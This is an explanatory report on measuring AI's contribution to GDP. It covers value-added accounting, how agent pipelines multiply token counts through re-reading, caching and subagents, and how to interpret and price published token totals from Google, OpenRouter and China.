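# Measuring AI's economic contribution when agent pipelines multiply token and API counts

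## What tokens, revenue and value added each count

Measuring the economic contribution of artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how much of a country's production comes from AI and how much people gain from using it. AI companies report how much text their models process and how much money customers pay them. Both figures have grown very fast, partly for reasons that have little to do with the value of the final product. Businesses increasingly run AI models inside automated software that calls a model many times to finish one job. AI companies also sell to one another, so several companies can record sales for one finished product. Statisticians who compile gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, faced the problem of overlapping sales long before AI, and they count value added instead of sales to avoid it.

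### Tokens, calls and pipelines

Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, read and write text in tokens. A token can be a short word, part of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives two rules of thumb for English, four characters to a token and 75 words to 100 tokens, so a 1,500-word memo comes to about 2,000 tokens. The same memo can have a different count on another model, because models divide text differently.

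Tokens are also the usual unit of billing. Providers quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input tokens (the text a customer sends) and output tokens (the text the model generates). They discount cached tokens, which are input that the customer sends again after the provider has already processed it. Some models also generate reasoning tokens before their visible answer. Customers pay for these as output, so the bill for a one-line reply may cover far more tokens than the reply contains.

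A customer's program reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), and each request is an API call. An agent pipeline is software in which models act in repeated steps, use tools such as a search engine, and pass work to other model calls. To fix a software bug, a pipeline might call a model to read the code, call it again to write a change, and call it once more after every failed test. The customer pays for the tokens in all of those calls to get one bug fixed. OpenAI advises customers to compare models by the total cost of completing a task, since a lower price per token may not mean a lower bill. Economists face a similar problem, because a token count measures how much work the machines did, which is only loosely related to what buyers value.

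### From sales to value added

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, defines an industry's gross output as the value of the goods and services it produces, which consists mainly of sales to final users and to other industries. Value added is gross output minus intermediate inputs (also called intermediate consumption), the goods and services the industry uses up in production. Value added is therefore the part of output that the industry's own labor and capital produced.

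BEA illustrates the terms with a kayak manufacturer that buys fiberglass, rubber, aluminum and energy, and employs one person to deliver the boats. Its revenue from kayaks is gross output, and the materials and energy it buys are intermediate inputs. The difference between the two is value added, which covers the employee's pay, local taxes and the owner's profit.

Final demand consists of purchases that producers do not use up in making other products within the period: household and government purchases, investment, and exports. Investment here means capital formation, spending on assets that producers use for more than a year. A server or software that lasts three years is therefore part of final demand even though a business buys it, while the electricity that runs the server is an input.

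Summing gross output across an economy counts inputs again at every stage of production. BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) uses the example of a car. The tire plant records its tires as output, and the car plant counts them again in the price of the car. The rubber and metal in the tires are counted three times, since their producers also record them as output. In 2007, US gross output was $26.2 trillion and GDP was $14.5 trillion, or about $1.80 of output for every dollar of GDP. Gross output is useful for studying how industries depend on one another, but a company's sales divided by GDP is not its share of the economy.

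Value added in these statistics is normally gross, meaning that depreciation, the wear and aging of equipment, has not been deducted. By the reasoning in the United Nations' *Production account*, a draft chapter of the 2025 edition of the international rules for national accounts, it should be net, because depreciation is a cost of production. Gross figures remain standard because depreciation is hard to estimate and analysts have long used them. The choice matters for AI because the industry spends heavily on chips. An AI company that owns its servers does not deduct their depreciation from its gross value added, but one that rents identical servers deducts the rent as an input. That value added is counted at the cloud company instead, so ownership affects how value added is divided between the companies but not their total.

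### One GDP by three routes

BEA can calculate GDP in three ways. The production route adds up value added over all industries. The spending route adds up household consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracts imports, because the other items include foreign-made goods. The income route adds up employees' pay, taxes on production less subsidies, operating surplus (roughly, profit before interest) and depreciation. The three totals are equal in principle, but BEA's estimates differ because each uses different source data with different timing. BEA calls the gap between the spending and income totals the statistical discrepancy, and generally considers the spending data more reliable.

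In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) describe a hypothetical software firm that pays $25 for a three-month license to an AI code generator and uses it to write a custom program, which it sells for $100. The $100 is investment because the buyer will use the program for years, while the $25 is an intermediate input because the license lasts only three months.

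| | AI provider | Software firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (industry output) | $25 | $100 | $125 |
| Intermediate consumption | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| Value added | $25 | $75 | $100 |
| of which employees' pay | $20 | $55 | $75 |
| of which operating surplus | $5 | $20 | $25 |

GDP is $100 under all three methods. The production method subtracts $25 of inputs from $125 of output. The spending method counts the one final purchase, the $100 program. The income method adds $75 of pay and $25 of surplus. The $125 of output includes the AI provider's $25 twice, once as its own sale and once in the price of the program.

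If the AI provider in the example is in another country, the program still sells for $100, but $25 of that is now an import, so domestic GDP falls to $75, all of it the software firm's value added. Suppose instead that the provider is domestic and charges by the token, and the software firm switches to an agent pipeline that uses 40 percent more tokens to write the same program. The firm's AI bill rises from $25 to $35, and industry output rises to $135. GDP stays at $100 because the buyer still pays $100 for the program. The AI provider's value added rises to $35 and the software firm's falls to $65, with the extra $10 coming out of the software firm's surplus. Value added therefore removes the double count, but AI companies' value added can rise without the economy producing any more.

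Highfill and colleagues warn that the $25 figure for AI's contribution to the program leaves out any effect the code generator had on the software firm's productivity. Any productivity gain is part of the firm's $20 surplus, and the accounts don't separate it from the rest.

### Five quantities and their uses

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from five quantities that people discuss as if they were one.

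| Quantity | In BEA's example | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | Any number, since the fee is flat | How many chips and how much power does the use of AI require? |
| Spending on AI | $25 | How much do buyers pay for AI, and how fast is demand growing? |
| AI companies' summed revenues | $25, or $125 if the software firm counts as an AI company | How much business do these companies do, including with each other? |
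| AI companies' value added | $25, or $100 on the wider definition | What share of GDP do AI companies produce? |
| Gains to users | Unknown | How much better off are the businesses and people who use AI? |

Token counts suit the planning of power and chips because both are physical quantities. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, use a related fact, that computing rises in proportion to electricity use for a given mix of chips. They convert estimates of data centers' electricity use into hours of chip time, and then into dollars at rental prices. A planner who starts from customers' tokens must also account for the computing that companies use to train new models and run experiments. Data on this division are scarce, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of computing serves customers and half goes to research. If that is about right, a power forecast based only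 on customers' tokens misses about half the load.

A figure for AI spending needs to specify who is spending and on what. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing was $219 billion in 2025, but this is the rental value of the chips in use, including those used for training, not what customers paid for AI services. Spending also doesn't track the amount of computing. They estimate that spending on computing grew 142 percent in 2025 while the amount of computing grew 214 percent, because newer chips do more per dollar.

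Adding up AI companies' revenues counts some output twice when one company supplies another. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a 2026 Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues, describes AI developers buying or leasing much of their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. If the provider in BEA's example spent $10 of its $25 on a cloud company's computing, the two companies' revenues would sum to $35 and their value added to $25. Revenue can also understate value added. In another of the BEA economists' examples, a telecommunications company develops an AI customer-service application in-house. The accounts record $100 of investment and $100 of value added, although there was no sale.

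Value added is the only one of the five that an analyst can properly divide by GDP. Korinek and McKelvey observe that most AI production is an intermediate good and nets out of final GDP. This means that the $25 license purchase doesn't appear as a separate item of final spending, but the AI provider's $25 of value added is still included in the $100. Korinek and McKelvey also propose a measure called "AI GDP", which treats the AI sector as a separate economy trading with the human one. This measure departs from the standard accounting rules, so their figure for it can't be used as AI's share of official GDP.

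Official statistics do not yet isolate AI's share of value added. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) point out in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that BEA's tables of what each industry makes and buys have no product category for AI alone. Anyone estimating AI's share therefore has to split broader categories, such as software, using outside data. In June, BEA director Arora (2026) announced that the agency would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year. These concern AI production, and Arora lists the extent of AI's use and its impact on work and productivity as separate things to measure.

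GDP misses some of the gains to users. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) compares about 15.5 million paying ChatGPT subscribers in May 2025 with an estimated 400 million weekly users. Fewer than one user in 25 therefore paid, and household spending did not capture the benefit to the others.

### The order of work

To get from usage figures to value added, an analyst first finds out how much of the growth in tokens comes from pipelines that make more calls per job. Multiplying tokens by the price customers paid after discounts gives spending, which the analyst then sorts into final purchases, investment and inputs. Value added is AI companies' gross output minus all the inputs they use up, whether bought from one another or from outside suppliers such as power companies. A price index that allows for better models converts the dollar figures into a volume of output. Measuring users'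 gains requires separate evidence from experiments and surveys as well as accounts. The analyst can then estimate AI's share of GDP and try to forecast it.

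## How agent pipelines multiply calls and tokens

Language models retain nothing from one API call to the next, so an agent pipeline has to resend the earlier steps with every new call. Most of its tokens come from this repetition. Retries, checks and helper agents add more tokens.

### From one request to many calls

In the earlier bug-fixing example, the agent's software first sends the model a starting prompt containing general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the developer's request. The model replies with a command, such as one to open a file. The software runs the command, adds the reply and the file's text to the history, and sends the whole history back in a new call. Each such round is called a turn. The software adds test results to the history in the same way, and many pipelines also have the model review its change before they stop.

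The main agent can start subagents, which are separate model runs with their own histories, and it writes a brief for each one. A subagent starts without the main agent's history, so it often opens files the main agent has already read. Its report is added to the main agent's history, and the main agent sends that report to the model again on every later turn.

The number of calls per request varies widely. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) recorded ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The engineer's 746 requests led to 3,723 calls by the main agent, about five per request. Agents that work through a task on their own make far more. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined 600 published runs of coding agents and found medians of 60 to 134 turns, depending on the model and the agent software.

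### The arithmetic of re-reading

Let the starting prompt have S tokens, and let each turn add d tokens to the history, counting both the model's reply and the tool's result. Turn 1 sends S tokens, turn 2 sends S + d, and turn k sends S + (k − 1)d. Over n turns the model reads:

total input = nS + d·n(n − 1)/2

With a starting prompt of S = 5,000 tokens, d = 2,000 tokens added per call and n = 40 calls, the starting prompt accounts for 200,000 tokens and the growing history for 1,560,000, a total of 1.76 million. The run contains only about 85,000 tokens of distinct text (5,000 + 40 × 2,000), so the token count is about 21 times the amount of distinct text.

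Caching makes the bill much smaller than the token count suggests. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of caching mistakes in agents, puts the price of cached input at roughly a tenth of the normal price. In the 40-turn run, 83,000 input tokens are new (no later call sends the last turn's 2,000) and 1,677,000 are repeats. At a tenth of the price the repeats cost as much as 167,700 full-price tokens, so the input bill equals about 251,000. Longer runs widen the gap between text, tokens and money:

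| Turns | Distinct text | Input tokens | Input bill, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25,000 | 140,000 | 35,000 |
| 20 | 45,000 | 480,000 | 87,000 |
| 40 | 85,000 | 1,760,000 | 251,000 |
| 80 | 165,000 | 6,720,000 | 819,000 |

Doubling the run from 40 turns to 80 roughly doubles the text, but it multiplies input tokens by 3.8 and the bill by 3.3.

*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers charge between 5% and 50% of the normal price for cached input. The 40-turn run costs the equivalent of about 167,000 full-price input tokens at 5% and 922,000 at 50%. The table leaves out the charge for output. If a quarter of the new text is output, and output costs five times as much as input, the run's 20,000 output tokens add the equivalent of another 100,000 full-price input tokens.

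Analysts often have only the total input and the number of turns. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), which describes a project that ran many agents at once, uses a simpler formula that ignores the starting prompt. With N agents, T turns each and m new tokens per turn, total input is N·m·T(T + 1)/2. Solving for m and multiplying by N·T gives an estimate of the distinct text. For 1.76 million input tokens, one agent and 40 turns, m is about 2,150 and the distinct text is about 86,000 tokens, close to the true 85,000.

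Repeats make up 95 percent of input in the 40-turn example, and records of real use show a similar pattern. Of the 993 million tokens that Vartziotis and colleagues recorded, 94.8 percent were cached text that the model re-read and only 0.37 percent were output, or about 260 re-read tokens for each token written. Kumar and Pandey simulated almost perfect caching and found that it covered 98.6 percent of input, so charging every token at the full price would overstate the cost about sevenfold. They also found that the number of turns accounts for 84 percent of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of tool results accounts for only 4 percent. The formula explains part of this difference, because total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns but only in proportion to the text added per turn.

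Some agent software limits this growth by summarizing or cutting old history. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares re-sending the full history with capping each call at 4,000 tokens, assuming each turn adds 500 tokens. Re-sending the full history uses about 6 times as many input tokens over 100 turns and 13 times as many over 200. A provider that introduced such a cap could therefore report far fewer tokens while its customers completed the same jobs.

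### What subagents add

Subagents can raise or lower the total, depending on whether they repeat the main agent's reading or take over some of its work. Suppose the main agent in the example still runs its 40 turns, and three subagents then check the result from different angles. Each has its own 5,000-token prompt and runs for 20 turns, mostly reading files that the main agent has already read. According to the table, each adds 480,000 input tokens. The total rises 82 percent, from 1.76 million to 3.2 million, although the pipeline has read little new material.

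The input bill more than doubles, from 251,000 full-price tokens to 511,000. Caching works only when a call begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, and each subagent begins with a different brief. *Spine* (2026), citing earlier experiments, notes that ordinary caching can't reuse shared material that follows different openings. Each subagent's first reading of every file is therefore billed at full price.

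If the 40 turns of work divide cleanly into four independent parts, and four agents take ten turns each, they use 4 × 140,000 = 560,000 input tokens. This is less than a third of the single agent's total, because no agent re-reads the others' history. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If a single link connects two parts of a job, splitting the job at that link cannot increase the total re-reading. The proof assumes that the planner knows the job's structure in advance, which an agent starting on an unfamiliar problem usually doesn't.

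Logs can also miss subagents' work. Vartziotis and colleagues found that Claude Code's main log recorded only the last call of each subagent, though a subagent made 12.6 calls on average. For 106 delegated jobs, the main log recorded 6.0 million tokens, while the subagents' own logs recorded 59.8 million. An analyst using only the main log would count about a tenth of the delegated tokens and see no sign that any were missing.

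### How many tokens coding agents use

The most detailed study of tokens per task is *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), in which Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same agent software. Each model attempted all 500 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark four times. The tasks are real problems from open-source software projects, with tests that check each fix.

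On average, an agent task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and about 3,500 times as many as a coding question with a single answer. The abstract rounds both ratios to 1,000. The ratios show how much a market-wide token count can rise when customers move from chat to agents, but they don't measure the overhead that a pipeline adds to a given job, because chatting about code and repairing a software project are different jobs.

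The cost came mainly from input rather than output. A closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that re-read cached text accounted for the most tokens and the most dollars at every stage of the work, even though an output token costs tens of times as much as a cached one.

Token use was also hard to predict. The most expensive of the four runs of a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the largest difference was 30-fold. Models' advance estimates of their own token use were too low and correlated with the actual figures at 0.39 at best. Jiaxin Pei, a co-author of the paper, told Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, that this unpredictability is the basic obstacle to charging for an agent's results.

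Higher token use came with little extra accuracy. Bai and colleagues ranked each task's four runs by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off. The more expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Task difficulty can't explain the pattern, because the comparison is between runs of the same task. The result doesn't show that a spending limit would be harmless, though, because failure can itself cause high cost when a stuck agent keeps spending.

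Customers pay for failed runs too. There were 100 tasks that all eight models failed and 230 that all eight solved. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens per task on the failures than on the successes, while the gap for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 was under half a million. Two providers could therefore report very different token volumes for the same completed work.

### Measurements of multi-agent systems

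According to early figures that Anthropic published in 2025, quoted by the software developer Willison, its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as chats, or nearly four times as many as single agents. A multi-agent system also beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on the company's internal research test. The token ratios describe typical use rather than the same task done each way, and people probably give multi-agent systems larger jobs.

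The mix of tasks can even reverse the ratio. In a 2025 competition on industrial equipment, single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) attributes this to the single-agent part of the test containing mostly the type of task that uses the most tokens.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* by giving the same 354 programming tasks to three commercial coding agents, once with subagents available and once without. Subagents multiplied average token use by 1.41 to 3.31, depending on the product. Although subagents can work in parallel, they also increased average running time in 14 of 15 combinations of product and benchmark.

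The table shows their results on two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (short repairs) and LoopsBench (long development projects). Tokens per solved task is tokens per task divided by the share of tasks solved, so it includes the tokens used in failed runs.

| Product and benchmark | Tokens per task, without → with subagents | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, SWE-bench Verified | 1.3M → 3.4M | 71% → 71% | 1.9M → 4.7M |
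| Claude Code, SWE-bench Verified | 1.0M → 2.1M | 83% → 59% | 1.2M → 3.6M |
| Kimi Code, SWE-bench Verified | 1.0M → 1.0M | 77% → 59% | 1.3M → 1.7M |
| Codex, LoopsBench | 11.5M → 51.7M | 21% → 25% | 53M → 207M |
| Claude Code, LoopsBench | 15.5M → 21.7M | 7% → 21% | 217M → 101M |
| Kimi Code, LoopsBench | 11.3M → 41.5M | 25% → 25% | 45M → 166M |

Subagents reduced tokens per solved task only for Claude Code on LoopsBench, where it solved six of the 28 projects instead of two while using 40 percent more tokens. Four extra projects is weak evidence, and neither of the other two products showed the same saving. On short repairs, subagents left Codex's success rate unchanged and lowered the rates of Claude Code and the third product.

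Li and colleagues also read the logs of all 1,062 runs with subagents and found coordination failures in 650, such as agents overwriting each other's files or using up the time limit. In one run, Kimi Code divided 22 commands of a program among 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish. Only two had reported back when the 40 minutes ran out, and the program passed 92 of its 440 tests. A provider's statistics would include the tokens those subagents used like any others.

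### Telling useful tokens from waste

The tokens an agent pipeline uses before its final answer include checks and searches that may have made the answer right, so they should not all be treated as overhead. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to treating them that way when it classes input, reasoning and communication between agents as intermediate products, and only the final response as output. But the customer pays for all the tokens in one bill, and the national accounts classify purchases, not kinds of token.

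The cost per success is a better test. The three checkers in the earlier example raise the input bill from 251,000 to 511,000 full-price tokens, so they must roughly double the success rate to keep the cost per success from rising. That is impossible if the single agent already succeeds more than 49 percent of the time. The checkers may still be worth paying for, because an undetected bug can cost a company far more than tokens do. Deciding whether they are worth it requires knowing the cost of a failure, which token data don't include.

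A comparison should also give the single agent an equal computing budget, since a group of agents may do better only because it uses more computing. *PACE* (2026) cites a question-answering experiment in which single agents matched or beat groups of debating agents once both had the same number of reasoning tokens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) held prompts, tools and computing constant across 260 configurations. Compared with a single agent, groups ranged from 80.8 percent better on financial analysis to 70 percent worse on step-by-step planning. Adding agents tended to lower performance on task types that a single agent already got right more than about 45 percent of the time. The short repairs in the table, on which single agents succeeded 71 to 83 percent of the time, fit that pattern with newer models.

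Kim and colleagues also found evidence that checking limits errors in a way that extra computing alone does not. Errors grew 17.2-fold in systems whose agents worked separately, but only 4.4-fold where a coordinator checked the agents' work before combining it. Li and colleagues likewise saw subagents help when they independently tested the main agent's work, tried alternative solutions or handled separate pieces of the job.

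Splitting research among agents can also improve results. Yuan and colleagues' method, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a clean split, raised the score on a test of long research reports from 51.5 to 55.2. It used slightly fewer input tokens, but output tokens rose from 7 million to 20 million, so the total cost may have been higher. On command-line tasks, whose steps depend closely on one another, the method scored slightly below a single agent, and three other multi-agent methods did clearly worse while using more tokens.

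The best evidence that pipelines waste tokens is that they can drop some without hurting the result. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted parts of agents' histories in 9,400 runs. When they left the latest two turns intact, the number of tasks solved did not fall significantly in 37 of 42 tests, so the agents did not need much of the text they were re-reading. But after accounting for caching, the deletions did not lower the estimated cost in any of the 42 tests. Changing old text makes the provider charge full price for everything after the change, and agents often fetched the deleted material again. Some re-reading is therefore unnecessary but cheaper to keep.

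Working habits also add tokens that the job doesn't need. The engineer whose work Vartziotis and colleagues recorded often kept one session open across several tasks, so calls for later tasks included the history of earlier ones. Starting a new session for each task would have cut the tokens read from cache by up to 76 percent, though some tasks would then have needed extra calls to recover lost information. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) finds that more careful task descriptions can substantially reduce token use on some coding tasks.

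Using more agents than a task needs also adds calls and tokens. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, gave teams of eight agents a task with only four parts. The four agents with no part of their own sent 62 percent of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. Averages per agent can hide growth in a team's total token use. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, while the team's total kept rising.

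These tests require logs that link tokens to tasks and outcomes, including the subagents' own logs. A provider's total token count isn't enough, because it doesn't show the jobs or whether they succeeded. The tests also require several runs of each task, because two runs of the same agent often differ in cost by as much as a pipeline change would alter it.

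## Reading token statistics and turning them into spending

Few analysts get logs that link tokens to jobs. Most start from totals that AI companies, resellers and governments publish. These totals cover different customers, products and periods, so the analyst has to establish what a total counts before pricing it. List prices tend to overstate spending, because buyers usually pay far less per token.

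### What the main totals cover

Google publishes the best-known series of token counts. Chief executive Sundar Pichai reported 980 trillion tokens a month "across all our services" in July 2025. In October he reported 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion), more than 20 times the level a year earlier, according to CRN Asia's *Google's CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users*. By 2026 the monthly total had reached 3.2 quadrillion, which PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* describes as covering all of Google's consumer and developer AI products.

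Google also reports token traffic for its API alone. It reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up 40 percent in three months, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). That comes to about 1.4 quadrillion a month. The 1.3 quadrillion reported for October 2025 covers every Google service, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that Google's token traffic had barely grown in a year. The matching API figure for late 2025 is about 14 trillion tokens a day, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026). The October 2026 rate is 46 trillion a day, more than three times as much.

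OpenRouter is a marketplace that resells API access to models from almost every major developer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reconstructed its weekly volume from archived web pages and found that it grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. About half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use go to programming. According to Mboizi's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (2026), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found in OpenRouter's data that agents used roughly five times as many tokens as people and that about 85 percent of the usage was cached input. Agents therefore account for about five-sixths of the tokens on OpenRouter, which serves mainly developers. Their share would be lower in a total that included everyone who chats with an AI app.

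China has an official national count of daily token use. The head of its National Data Administration put it at just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025, 100 trillion at the end of that year and 140 trillion in March 2026, as the Fujian government (2026) reported. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that the count had passed 500 trillion by June 2026. State television was still quoting "over 500 trillion" in November, in a report that Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) relays without a reference date. Treating that as a November figure would wrongly suggest that growth had stopped in June.

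Converting every total to a daily rate removes one source of confusion:

| Total | As published | Per day | Whose tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 43 trillion | All Google services |
| Google, 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 107 trillion | All consumer and developer products |
| Google API, October 2026 | Nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 trillion | API traffic only |
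| OpenRouter, October 2026 | 164 trillion a week | 23 trillion | Buyers who use this reseller |
| China, June 2026 | Over 500 trillion a day | Over 500 trillion | National total |

Yang also quotes 500 trillion tokens for Microsoft, but that figure covers the first half of 2025, so it comes to under 3 trillion a day.

The Chinese series has some oddities. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) puts the official 2025 total at 21.1 quadrillion tokens, an average of 58 trillion a day. Steady percentage growth from 1 trillion to 100 trillion a day would have produced only about 8 quadrillion over the year. Either most of the growth came early in 2025 or the annual total covers more than the daily series. The daily figure then rose 40 percent in the first three months of 2026 and about 260 percent in the next three, which could reflect wider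 coverage as well as heavier use. The counting rules are also unfinished. Yicai's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of the National Data Administration listed better standards for metering and billing tokens among the agency's next tasks.

### Questions to ask of a total

EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) reports 165.94 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 13.94 trillion for US models in the last full week of November 2026. These can't be worldwide totals, because China's official count implies more than 3,500 trillion tokens a week, and Google's API alone handles about 320 trillion, some 23 times the figure for all US models. The numbers are close to OpenRouter's weekly volume, so they probably describe that one marketplace. They also don't show where the users are. Yang quotes OpenRouter's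 chief operating officer as saying that Chinese models are "disproportionately represented in agent workflows run by US companies."

An analyst who adds companies' token totals together may count some tokens twice and miss others. If a developer reaches a Google model through OpenRouter, both companies can count the same tokens, just as gross output counts a supplier's sale again in the value of its customer's product. Yang notes that many Chinese companies run models on their own servers, and that public rankings don't include this use.

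**Does the total include free use and the company's own use?** Google's token total across all its products includes services for which users pay nothing per token, such as the AI summaries above its search results. Any money those summaries bring in reaches Google as search revenue, which grew 17 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Multiplying the summaries' tokens by an API price would count spending that never happened. The same applies to tokens that a company's own engineers use to write its software, so an analyst needs to know whether the total includes them.

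Cached text makes up most of the tokens on platforms that serve agents, and reasoning tokens add to the total. The Decoder, an AI news site, argued that Google's figure of 1.3 quadrillion tokens mostly reflected computing effort rather than real use. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which analyzes OpenRouter's records, reports the agentic, cached and reasoning shares of all tokens separately. An analyst should ask any provider for this breakdown, since the shares overlap (an agent's tokens can also be cached) and each affects cost differently.

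**Does the count include images and video?** In April 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said its Doubao model was processing over 120 trillion tokens a day, most of China's official total at the time. Yang attributes the volume mainly to AI-generated video and says one video can use tens of millions of tokens. At 20 million, one video would use as many tokens as 10,000 of the 1,500-word memos described earlier. A country whose residents make many videos can have a far higher token count than one whose companies use AI mostly for text, and the gap is a poor guide to the value of either country's AI use.

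### When token use becomes a target

In early 2026 some large companies began treating employees' token use as a sign of how well they had adopted AI. Meta and Shopify built internal leaderboards that ranked staff by token use, according to DigitalToday's summary of an April CNBC report. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would worry if an engineer paid $500,000 a year did not use $250,000 worth of computing. People in the industry called the habit "tokenmaxxing."

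An employee can climb such a leaderboard without doing more work. Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, pointed out that sending the same query to ten places or running a loop repeatedly costs a lot and produces nothing. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3* adds that an agent that spends two hours getting a task wrong scores higher on this measure than one that gets it right in five minutes. Yang describes a case without employees, in which bargaining bots on Chinese shopping sites use many tokens talking to one another but complete no business.

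Amazon and Meta shut down their leaderboards in May, and Microsoft canceled subscriptions to Claude Code (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Other companies set cheaper models as the default for staff. Uber spent its whole AI budget for the year in four months, then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*).

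None of these reports measures how many tokens the leaderboards added. The best available hint comes from Ramp, which runs corporate cards and expense software and can see what its business customers pay for AI. Roytburg reports that the top 1 percent of spenders on Ramp, who supply about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut AI spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. Price cuts explain some of that drop. But because spending is so concentrated, a policy change at a few dozen firms can move a national total, so an analyst who sees a change in the trend of a token series around mid-2026 shouldn't read it as a change in how useful AI is.

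Tokens that employees used to climb a leaderboard still belong in an estimate of spending, because their employers paid for them.

### From tokens to a bill

A provider's invoice depends on the type of each token and the model that processed it. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) sets out the cost of a run in four parts, which an analyst can add up over models and combine with flat fees:

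spending = sum over models of [P_in × (U + 1.25W + 0.1R) + P_out × O] + subscription fees

P_in and P_out are the model's input and output prices per million tokens. U, W, R and O are token counts in millions. U is uncached input, W is input that the provider stores in its cache, R is input it reads from the cache, and O is output, including reasoning. The multipliers 1.25 and 0.1 are Anthropic's, and other providers use different ones.

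The last section's arithmetic left out the extra charge for cache writes. With that charge, each token of the starting prompt in the 40-turn run costs 1.25 + 39 × 0.1 = 5.15 times the input price, not 40 times.

*Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives one model's list prices per million tokens in July 2026: $5.00 for uncached input, $6.25 for cache writes, $0.50 for cache reads and $25.00 for output. The same input can therefore cost 12.5 times as much on a run that starts with an empty cache as on one that reads it all from the cache. Some logs combine uncached input, cache writes and cache reads in one field, so analysts need the provider's invoice to determine the cost.

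If a token total comes without a breakdown, the analyst has to estimate the cached share from similar use. Mboizi quotes $4.00 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.40 for cached input. With OpenRouter's 85 percent cached share, input costs an average of $0.94 per million, so using the list price for every token would overstate input spending by a factor of 4.3. With the 95 percent share found in the coding logs discussed earlier, the average is $0.58 and the factor is 6.9. Either share would probably be too high for a chat service, because people send short messages and often start new conversations.

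Actual invoices are better than any such reconstruction. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), which tested whether AI agents can build models of the El Niño climate cycle, retrieved the billed cost of nearly every model call it made through OpenRouter. Dividing each bill by the input tokens gives an approximate effective price (slightly too high for input alone, because the bills include output):

| Model | Input tokens | Cached | Bill | Per million input tokens |
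|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 308.1M | 95.3% | $132.37 | $0.43 |
| Kimi K3 | 120.3M | 99.2% | $43.69 | $0.36 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.4M | 98.0% | $21.48 | $0.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7M | 93.2% | $7.67 | $0.16 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.1M | 98.2% | $5.97 | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.0M | 98.4% | $2.43 | $0.04 |
| Three models on subscriptions | 485.4M | 97.2–99.4% | Fixed fee | n/a |

Caching was high everywhere, so most of the elevenfold range in price comes from the choice of model. An average price also has to be weighted by token use. The six effective prices in the table have a simple average of $0.23 per million tokens, but the total bill of $213.61 for 687.6 million tokens works out to $0.31 per million, because Qwen3-Max, the most expensive model, used 45 percent of the tokens. Multiplying total tokens by the simple average would understate the bill by a quarter.

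### Market-wide prices

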